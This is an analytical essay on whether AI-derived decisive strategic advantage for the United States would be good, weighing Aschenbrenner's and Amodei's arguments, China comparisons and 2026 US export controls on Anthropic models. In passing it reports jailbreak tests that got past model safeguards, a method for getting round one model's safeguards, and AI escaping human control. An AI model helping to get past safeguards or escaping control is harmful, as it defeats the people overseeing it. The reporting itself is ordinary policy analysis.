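# Would Decisive American Power from AI Be Good, and Should One Country's Values Prevail?

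## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

Some advocates of advanced AI want the United States to build it first because they expect it to give the country power that no rival could resist. Most of the argument over this proposal is about whether it would work and about the risk of war or accident along the way. The question here is whether it would be good if a US-led project succeeded and gave the United States that power.

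A US-led project here means one that the US government runs or directs, alone or as the senior partner in a coalition, to build AGI or superintelligence. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

"Superintelligence" now has an official American use with a much weaker meaning. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Business Today reported in *'AI is like fake news'* that the new term covers exactly what US law already counted as AI. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* uses the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" for a race that includes data centers, chip exports and a competition for schoolchildren.

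### Decisive power and an ordinary lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The term describes a capacity, so a state could hold such an advantage and never use it.

It is hard to picture what would count as decisive power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author calls speculative, gives examples of what the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly do: automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed, or maneuver other governments into doing what it wants without using force. It might also stop anyone else from building a superintelligence.

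A country can be much stronger than all others without having decisive power. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the US was far more powerful than its opponents but, by this account, failed to get the political result it wanted. (Iraq is arguable, since the old regime did fall.) A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few dozen or few hundred inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have often responded violently to attempts at contact. Outsiders have far better technology, but they have not got their way there by means they would consider morally acceptable.

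The island is an imperfect example, because outsiders have little to gain from it and could easily destroy everyone on it if they were willing to. But it is useful for the same reason, since it shows that a state can have the power to destroy people without being able to persuade them to adopt its values. Bostrom's definition is about domination. It is a separate question whether a state that could dominate the world could also make its values take hold without doing things those values forbid.

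*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two conditions for turning a lead in AI into a decisive military advantage. First, superintelligence would have to improve weapons suddenly. If it improved them gradually, rivals could build their own and keep rough parity, or they could see the danger coming and attack the project before it finished. Second, the leading country would need a way to counter nuclear weapons, because it could not dominate a rival that can still respond to an invasion by destroying the invader's cities.

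James Fearon doubts that AI could meet the nuclear condition. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that even AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defense against one. Nobody can test either under real conditions, and the nuclear power has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, random movement, computers cut off from any network, and other ways of delivering a bomb. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI would let one state overpower another by force. It has less bearing on the routes in Forethought's list that rely on persuasion or economic weight, because they don't require a government to overcome the other side's nuclear weapons.

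### Four theses that usually travel together

Advocates of a race tend to present their case as one argument. Mateusz separated it into four theses:

1. The theoretical thesis: it is possible to develop AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The beneficial US hegemony thesis: other things equal, it would be good for the US to be the first country to have that advantage.
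3. The practical thesis: the US can get there in the present situation, and soon enough to justify the enormous investment.
4. The race thesis: trying to develop such AI is America's best bet for ensuring that its values dominate the future, even if the attempt provokes its rivals or its allies.

Critics have mostly challenged the race thesis and focused less on the claim about hegemony. Someone can accept that American hegemony would be beneficial, other things equal, and still reject the race. The qualifier "other things equal" leaves open whether hegemony is worth the risks of pursuing it.

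An example with invented numbers shows how racing for a decisive advantage could be a mistake even if having one would be good. Suppose the present state of affairs scores 0 and a world with an American decisive advantage scores +10, so that the hegemony thesis is true by stipulation. Suppose also that racing gives a 40% chance of reaching that world, a 40% chance of an armed stalemate with China (−5), and a 20% chance of a great-power war or an AI that nobody controls (−100). The expected value of racing is 4 − 2 − 20 = −18, which is below the present state's 0, so the US does better to stay out of the race.

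An advocate of racing could reply that if China will race whatever the US does, staying out is not worth 0 and is perhaps worth much less than −18. That may be right, but it changes the estimated value of staying out, not the value of American hegemony. Someone could therefore support the race while thinking American hegemony bad, provided they thought Chinese hegemony worse and saw no third possibility.

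Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is dangerous on its supporters' own assumptions. If superintelligence would let one state overpower the rest, then a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project while it still can. And an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would be dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so the mere fear that a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike could set off a preventive attack, even if that fear is mistaken.

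The beneficial US hegemony thesis must be judged by what would happen after the US succeeded, meaning that it had gained a decisive advantage without a war breaking out on the way, and its AI did what the people in charge wanted. Assuming this success sets aside the theoretical and practical theses, and with them much of the case against racing. The remaining danger on Katzke and Futerman's list is that AI able to give a state supremacy abroad would also give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home. That danger comes from having the advantage rather than pursuing it, so it bears on whether the advantage would be beneficial.

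### Good for whom?

The thesis uses the word "good", but Mateusz notes that its supporters usually don't say good for whom. When pressed, they tend to say they mean American, Western or democratic values, or humans in general. They could mean at least four things.

People who say a decisive American advantage would be good could mean that it would be good for the US government, which would be safer from attack and freer to do as it liked. They could also mean that it would be good for Americans, the people who live under that government. What is good for the government is often good for the people, since a government that can protect its territory protects the people in it. But a government whose AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers depends less on the goodwill of its citizens, and could become stronger while they became worse off.

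The claim could instead be that American or democratic values, such as free elections and free speech, would become more secure or more widespread. Americans could grow rich and safe while those values weakened, for instance if their government came to rule foreigners who had no vote in it. Finally, the claim could be about humanity, more than 90% of which lives outside the United States.

A supporter of the project might say, "Decisive power would protect the United States from any attack. The United States is a democracy. So decisive power would protect democracy, and the world would be better off." This argument moves from the security of one country to the welfare of everyone in the world, and the shift is easy to miss because each sentence sounds reasonable and seems to follow from the one before. The step from American security to the protection of democracy depends on the United States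 remaining a democracy once its government has this power, and on democracy in other countries gaining from American safety. The step from there to a better world depends on the US using its position, or refraining from using it, in ways that leave other people better off. These assumptions may all be true, but the supporter has given no reason to believe them.

Mateusz states the four theses carefully, but a reader could still slip from one to another in the same way. The hegemony thesis is about what would be good for the US, while the race thesis is about whether American values dominate the future. Showing that a decisive advantage would be good for the US does not show that its values ought to prevail everywhere, or even that the US would benefit if they did.

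### How the idea reached Washington

American worry about losing an AI race to China goes back to 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars in federal money that year, warning American intelligence officials that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

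For several years, "the AI race" could mean little more than economic competition. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Two 2024 essays made the idea prominent. In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of a decisive economic and military advantage. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead.

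In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission had cited no evidence that China was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The following month, Katzke and Futerman judged that the call for a race to superintelligence had not yet influenced policy much. Most policymakers in Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China, a far more modest goal.

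The Trump administration has used grander language, but often for the same modest goal. Its 2025 AI Action Plan refers to "global dominance". But Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, one of the administration's AI advisers, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, and that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, explained winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A country could dominate in this sense, as a company dominates a market, and still be unable to make a nuclear-armed rival do anything.

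### The government's role in December 2026

As of December 2026 the US government has announced no program to build AGI, and private companies still build the most capable models. The closest thing to one is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. It brings together 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. Federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, as Stan reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026).

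How far the government will go to control them has changed. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, developers can volunteer to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part. Three days after the order, in a separate memorandum, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models to their own staff.

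Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and so cut off everyone, Americans included. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a narrow method of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic held that other public models could already do what the method had unlocked. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". (The company was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain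 risk.)

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Under the same terms, Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organizations. The two sides negotiated this in private, and the next company has no published criteria to follow.

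Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). It is unclear whose interests these were. The government presumably thought the order was good for national security, but customers in the US and every other country lost a product they were paying for, and those outside the US had no say in the decision.

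The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims one. By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for early access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with other governments.

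## The case for American decisive power

The two best-known advocates of an American lead are Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. Neither of them lays out the case premise by premise, and they differ on parts of it, but a strong version can draw on both:

1. Some country will gain decisive power from AI.
2. An authoritarian state with this power could make its rule permanent.
3. The United States would use the power with more restraint.
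4. A clear American lead would buy time to make AI safe, and would let the US stop the most dangerous technology from spreading.

The argument is that the American government would be a better holder of decisive power than whoever would have it otherwise, even if it isn't wise or kind. A list of things the US has done wrong is therefore not enough to refute the argument. But the comparison matters much less if it's possible for nobody to have decisive power.

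### Will some country gain decisive power?

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on speed. In *Situational Awareness* he expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would work on it day and night. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The US-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, and the Iraqis had had plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers against defenders like these. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, sensors, early stealth and tank sights.

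He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The arithmetic roughly works if a century of progress takes a decade. Technology would then move ten times as fast as before, so a lead of two or three years would be like a lead of 20 or 30 years in 1991. A lead of a few months, though, would equal only a few years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner believes months might still be enough, because during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, a few months could separate AI at about the human level from AI far above it. The stronger AI might be able to shut down an opponent's military by hacking alone.

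The Gulf War is good evidence about what happens on a battlefield, but weaker evidence about decisive power in Bostrom's sense. The coalition had the limited aim of getting Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear arsenal, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones to sabotage warheads, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. James Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes apply to all of these methods, and nobody has the evidence to settle the matter. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says only that he isn't sure nuclear deterrence would hold and that the stakes are too high to count on it. His uncertainty is a reason to prepare for the possibility,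 but it doesn't establish the premise that some country *will* gain decisive power.

Amodei gives a reason to think somebody will build very powerful AI. The recipe is simple and the rewards are enormous, so he expects that authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies stopped. He also worries that whoever is ahead could use AI to improve AI and extend their lead. But the same essay describes a world in which several powers have such AI and none can overpower the rest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line. Anthropic expects an ongoing contest for advantage.

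A supporter of American decisive power can't easily accept both pictures. If the contest never ends, the alternative to American dominance may be a world that nobody dominates. A reason to prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance isn't by itself a reason to prefer it to such a world.

### Permanent dictatorship

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police officers and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner imagines a ruler with millions of robotic police, near-perfect lie detection, and AI that checks each citizen for disloyalty. Since the machines would obey only the ruler, he would not have to fear a coup or a popular uprising. Amodei has the same worry, noting that human enforcers often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be and that AI would have none. AI could also compile lists of dissidents from the world's electronic communications,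 or spend years shaping the opinions of each person who talks to it.

This is the most persuasive part of the case. It doesn't require any exotic weapon, only that AI can replace the people whose refusal has brought down governments in the past. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. (Whether China's leaders want to rule anyone else is another matter, and critics dispute this picture of them.)

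But none of this requires power over other countries. Amodei says that even if rival blocs kept each other in check, each could repress its own population, and people without powerful AI would find it very hard to resist. So American decisive power would not end permanent dictatorship in China unless the US used it to change how China is governed.

Aschenbrenner proposes nearly the opposite. Once it was clear that the US would win, he would offer China a deal. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. The Chinese Communist Party could keep its robotic police. The plan might prevent a single dictatorship from ruling the whole world, which would be an enormous benefit. But it would leave more than a billion people under the kind of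 rule he describes as potentially permanent, so supporters of the plan can't count those people's liberation among its benefits.

### The argument from error correction

One argument for expecting the United States to do better with this much power is that American values are better. Aschenbrenner says this isn't his only reason for fearing dictators. He also believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". He trusts error correction, experimentation, competition and adaptation, and quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 defense of free speech: "time has upset many fighting faiths".

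This argument assumes that every government, including one's own, is badly wrong about something and can't tell what it is. A government's current values then matter less than its ability to discover its mistakes and change course. In a democracy, critics can publish, voters can remove leaders, and courts can strike down laws. If the US had been able to make its values permanent in 1900, when most American women could not vote, it would have made that exclusion permanent too. Someone could accept all this and still think that Chinese values are, on the whole, slightly better than American ones at present, because the argument compares ways of changing values rather than the values themselves.

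It is less clear that the argument supports giving one country decisive power. Countries correct their errors partly by watching each other. East and West Germany ran different systems side by side for forty years, and people could see that East Germans were trying to reach the West. A country that persists in a mistake may also lose trade, talented people or wars to countries that don't. A state with decisive power would have much less to fear from such losses. It could still learn from other countries if it left them free to experiment, but nothing would force it to leave them free or to learn from them.

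The natural reply is that much competition would continue inside the United States. Parties would still contest elections, courts would still rule against presidents, and states would still set their own policies. The years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the US had no equal, offer some evidence for this. The president's party lost the White House in 1992 and 2000, and Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in 2004, eleven years before the whole country did.

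The reply is about half right. A democracy is more likely than a dictatorship to correct a serious mistake, but several independent democracies are more likely to correct it than one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in any decade a democracy has a 20% chance of noticing and reversing a serious mistake, and a dictatorship has a 2% chance. The probability that the mistake survives fifty years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, in the democracy, and 0.98⁵, or about 90%, in the dictatorship. If five democracies think independently and all copy whichever finds the mistake first, they have 25 chances between them, and the probability that the mistake survives falls to 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%.

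Real democracies share many blind spots, so the last figure is far too optimistic. But the order of the three results holds as long as the countries are at least partly independent. Error correction is a good reason to prefer a dominant America to a dominant dictatorship, and a better reason to prefer several free countries to either. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on the premise that somebody is bound to dominate.

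Competition inside the US is also best at correcting mistakes that hurt people who can complain effectively. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, so if an American policy harmed Indonesians, for example, the party responsible might never lose votes over it.

The reply also assumes that elections and courts would keep working after the government had such AI. Aschenbrenner is confident that they would. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as saying that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US might run such a project, concedes that the traditional checks were not designed for power this concentrated.

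Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who held decisive power would find it hard not to crush dissent and impose a grand plan on humanity. He hopes that Americans will follow the Framers of the Constitution and let very different values flourish. If they did, much of the competition he cares about would survive. The error-correction argument explains why such restraint would be valuable, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from a government that no one can resist.

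### Amodei's coalition and its limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy". He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favor democracy on its own, since it helps with propaganda and surveillance at least as much as with anything supporters of democracy want to do. He therefore argues that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and keeping adversaries from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them.

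The coalition would then have military superiority as a stick and the benefits of powerful AI as a carrot. It would offer a share in those benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits. In the best case this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

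A coalition might restrain the United States in ways American institutions alone would not, because allies can object and threaten to leave. The more the US needed them, the more weight that threat would carry. Countries outside the coalition would be offered benefits for joining and threatened with consequences for refusing. Joining to get new medicines is an ordinary bargain, but a government that joins because it would otherwise face what Amodei calls "a superior foe" is giving in to a threat, even if the medicines are just as good.

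In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears most, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people entirely illegitimate, but existing law doesn't reliably rule them out. He thinks the government could probably record every conversation Americans have in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

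Amodei finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and for AI that advises on strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he suggests requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, banning the government from using them against Americans, and giving anyone facing government action a right to AI as capable as the government's own.

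These limits are sensible, but they add a condition to the premise that the US would use decisive power with restraint. It would first have to adopt rules that it mostly does not have yet. The rules also mainly cover what a government may do to its own citizens. For the rest of the world, Amodei hopes for an international taboo and suggests that certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons might count as crimes against humanity, but he does not explain who would prosecute a country that nobody could resist.

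*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a military that had just invaded one country and whose commander was trying to starve another. The objection matters because the premise is about what the US would actually do. A dictatorship with the same power might do worse, so the objection doesn't refute the comparison, but it does suggest that a democratic government isn't much protection for people who live outside the country.

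### Does safety require dominance or only a lead?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both argue that a lead gives a country more time to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner thinks that during an intelligence explosion, a country may need to wait six months for better assurance that the AI is safe, or move much of the available computing power from making AI stronger to making it controllable. It could do this without falling behind its rival if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. Amodei likewise describes a lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

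Anthropic turned this into a policy target in a May 2026 paper. It said American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argued that the US and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. In the paper's favorable scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The paper relies heavily on America's advantage in chips, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

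Anthropic argues that if the US and China were nearly tied in AI, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also has evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, and *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. Still, it's plausible that companies and governments take more care when they aren't about to lose.

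But this is an argument for being ahead, and a country can be ahead without being able to dominate others. A country with a two-year lead that pauses for six months is still eighteen months in front, whether or not it can disarm anyone. The hegemony thesis also assumes success, and by then the leader has already used most of the extra time, well or badly. A safer route to decisive power is a reason to want a lead, but it doesn't show that the power would be good to have.

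Aschenbrenner could answer that the distinction makes no practical difference, because a two-year lead in superintelligence is decisive power. He may be right, but then the lead would give the US time to be careful without ensuring that it is, because every month it spends on safety is a month of military advantage it gives up. If a few months can decide who dominates the world, the government will be most reluctant to slow down just when slowing down is most important.

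American companies also race against each other, and a two-year lead over China doesn't help a company that is six weeks ahead of an American competitor. Amodei recognizes this and wants common legal rules for AI companies in democracies. Those rules would have to provide much of the benefit that he and Aschenbrenner expect from the lead.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy, which he says some people privately call "hegemony" or "crush China", is against American interests whatever one's ethics. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control or align superintelligence. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, he calls the contest a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either builds superintelligence. A buffer of one or two years would answer this objection only if someone can solve the control problem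 in that time, and neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner can promise that.

Anthropic adds that safety talks with China are most likely to be productive when the US has a large advantage. In the first Chinese reaction, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that the company had recommended tougher measures to slow China down instead of dialogue and cooperation. A hostile article in an official newspaper is weak evidence about what Chinese negotiators would do, but it suggests that the measures that create the lead may also make China less willing to talk.

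### Stopping dangerous technology from spreading

Preventing proliferation does seem to require more than a lead in AI. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence will produce cheap new ways to kill enormous numbers of people, and that North Korea or a terrorist group will get hold of them. Somebody would have to prevent this, even in countries that don't want to cooperate.

He doesn't expect treaties to manage it, because a cheater could gain too much. In the 1980s the US and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and secretly building more would not have let either side overpower the other. With superintelligence, a country that cheated and got a few months ahead might win everything, so each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat too. He proposes instead that the US win first and then enforce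 the rules, as he says it did with nuclear weapons, when it offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation. He calls this the only path that has been shown to work.

The nuclear history doesn't fit his conclusion very well. The US and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, when each could destroy the other. American power helped sustain the treaty, but so did the cooperation of a rival the US could not dominate. Earlier, when the US was the only nuclear power, it failed to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Katzke and Futerman, in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, point out that the arms race that followed brought the US closer to destruction than it had ever been.

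Aschenbrenner might say that this proves his point, because a country with superintelligence could do what the US could not do in 1946. He may be right, but he would then be relying on an unprecedented kind of power, and could no longer say that history shows that his path works.

### What would the US do with the power?

Mateusz complains that most recommendations from advocates of racing stop at reaching powerful AI before rivals do. If the US then had a large but not decisive advantage, it is hard to see what it would do next. It could attack China as China caught up, but it did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Mateusz is unconvinced that the advocates are vague on purpose to avoid alarming the public, because people that careful would not have called for a Manhattan Project in an official report that the Chinese government can read.

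Aschenbrenner does discuss what comes next. He would offer China a deal that includes a promise of noninterference, and he wants the deal to remove China's reason to attack the American project first. It might not do so, because such a promise is worth most when the other side can punish a violation, and by his own account China would no longer be able to punish the US.

Mateusz names Amodei as the exception. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests how other countries might become democratic without conquest. The coalition would provide AI that dictators could not censor or block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević and has written about how to organize against a dictator.

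Amodei gave his fullest answer in June 2026, when he described a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other, spread the economic benefits of AI, help each other through job losses, and reject AI-powered repression. Each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

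Amodei offers much more than most advocates do, and many people might like the world he describes. But he leaves out some of the hardest cases. He says the coalition would contain the regimes that remain committed to repression, but not how far it could go to contain them. He also does not say who would decide whether a member had broken the rules on repression, or what would happen if that member were the United States. In 2024 he thought even a temporary advantage would be enough, but he also hoped to make it durable, and he does not say when the coalition would give it up.

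It is also unclear whether this is a case for *American* decisive power. If the members shared so much AI that the US could not override them, the US would not have a decisive advantage, and Amodei would be defending a different arrangement. If the US kept the strongest AI for itself, its allies would have full authority over their own affairs only as long as Washington chose to respect it.

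## Whether Chinese dominance is the right comparison

Supporters of decisive American power often defend it by pointing out that China might have it instead. Most people in democracies would hate that, with good reason. But even if American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, that doesn't show it would be good, because both could be bad and a third outcome could be better than either. Supporters would also have to show that China would dominate if the US didn't, and even then they would have shown only that American dominance is the lesser evil.

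The ranking also leaves out the size of the difference. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, granted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever power built it, and asked why an outsider should cheer for either side. One commenter complained that people ask whether American AGI would be safer but not how much safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 15% with an American project and 22% with a Chinese one. The American project would be the better bet, but an all-out effort to help it win could easily add more than seven percentage points of risk.

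Erich Grunewald, another commenter, thought that hardly anyone has to choose between AGI in the US and AGI in China. A realistic choice might be between AGI in the US with China 6 to 12 months behind and the same outcome with China 3 to 6 months behind.

Chinese dominance doesn't look like the default outcome in late 2026 either. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks the gap has shrunk to two or three months, but he doubts that reaching AGI first would give anyone a lasting advantage. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and he expects rivals to copy AGI too. They disagree about how close China is to the US, but neither describes China as close to dominance. Aschenbrenner could reply that a few months might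 be decisive during an intelligence explosion, so China could still take the lead. That is a reason to take Chinese dominance seriously, but not to treat it as the only alternative.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the US would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". If people always treat Chinese dominance as the alternative to winning, no lead will feel large enough to them.

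### Reasons to prefer an American lead

Many of the reasons for preferring the US concern its institutions. Grunewald argued that because the Chinese state censors the press, the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project. If someone tried to seize power with an early AGI, American courts, voters, journalists and nonprofits would have some chance of stopping it. (Another commenter replied that the top labs don't publish much in either country.)

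Jackson Wagner added that a democracy gets several chances to change direction as AGI arrives. If AI transformed ordinary people's economic position, Wagner expected American politics to shift quickly, perhaps as far as a universal basic income. Others in the LessWrong debate thought China would share the wealth more fairly, since its rulers are socialists and keep its capitalists under control. Wagner replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that China has been reluctant to give consumers money even in recessions.

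Wagner also thought that far fewer people in China were working on the dangers of superintelligence. Mitchell Porter responded with a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which describes a Chinese debate that sometimes extends to human extinction but is much less prominent than the American one. Safety tests from that time don't show a clear difference between the two countries' models. In a test by Cisco, DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, but Meta's Llama 3.1 also failed to block 96% of them and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to block 86%.

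OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, reached the usual conclusion by a less usual route. The essay, on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts little weight on China's present repression. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police what people say, and superintelligence might let central planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. OscarD therefore expected, tentatively, that the average person in such a future would live fairly well. (The essay takes a mostly utilitarian view, and someone who values freedom for its own sake would rate this future much lower.)

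OscarD worried more about the loss of moral progress. Over recent centuries people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and OscarD attributed most of that change to the West. A state that made Xi's ideas permanent could miss most of what a better future might contain. OscarD blamed the Party's system of government rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares the culture and is far more liberal. A LessWrong commenter cited supporting evidence from Christian Welzel's 2011 analysis of surveys from 87 countries. After Welzel controlled for education and access to knowledge, Asia and the West no longer differed significantly in their support for personal autonomy, gender equality and democracy.

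Like Aschenbrenner's argument from error correction, this argument favors a liberal America over the Party, but favors having several liberal countries even more. It also depends on America staying liberal, and one reader of the essay doubted that the Western system of government would survive AGI, no matter which country built it.

Democracies also have a better historical record. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a study of the worst atrocities since 1800, attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. Its researchers are not historians and call many of their classifications uncertain. There were also few democracies for much of that period, so they had fewer opportunities to commit atrocities. Still, the difference is enormous. It is less relevant to today's China than to Mao's because,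 by the study's account, the Party has long since replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic rule by technocrats, though it remains authoritarian.

### Reasons for doubt

One argument for preferring a Chinese lead starts from the Party's determination to stay in power. On LessWrong, the commenter MattJ argued that autocrats fear any opposition and a superintelligence could be a powerful opponent, so they might restrict it more tightly than democracies would. On this view, the more determined you think the Party is to keep power, the more you should trust it to stop an AI that is escaping human control.

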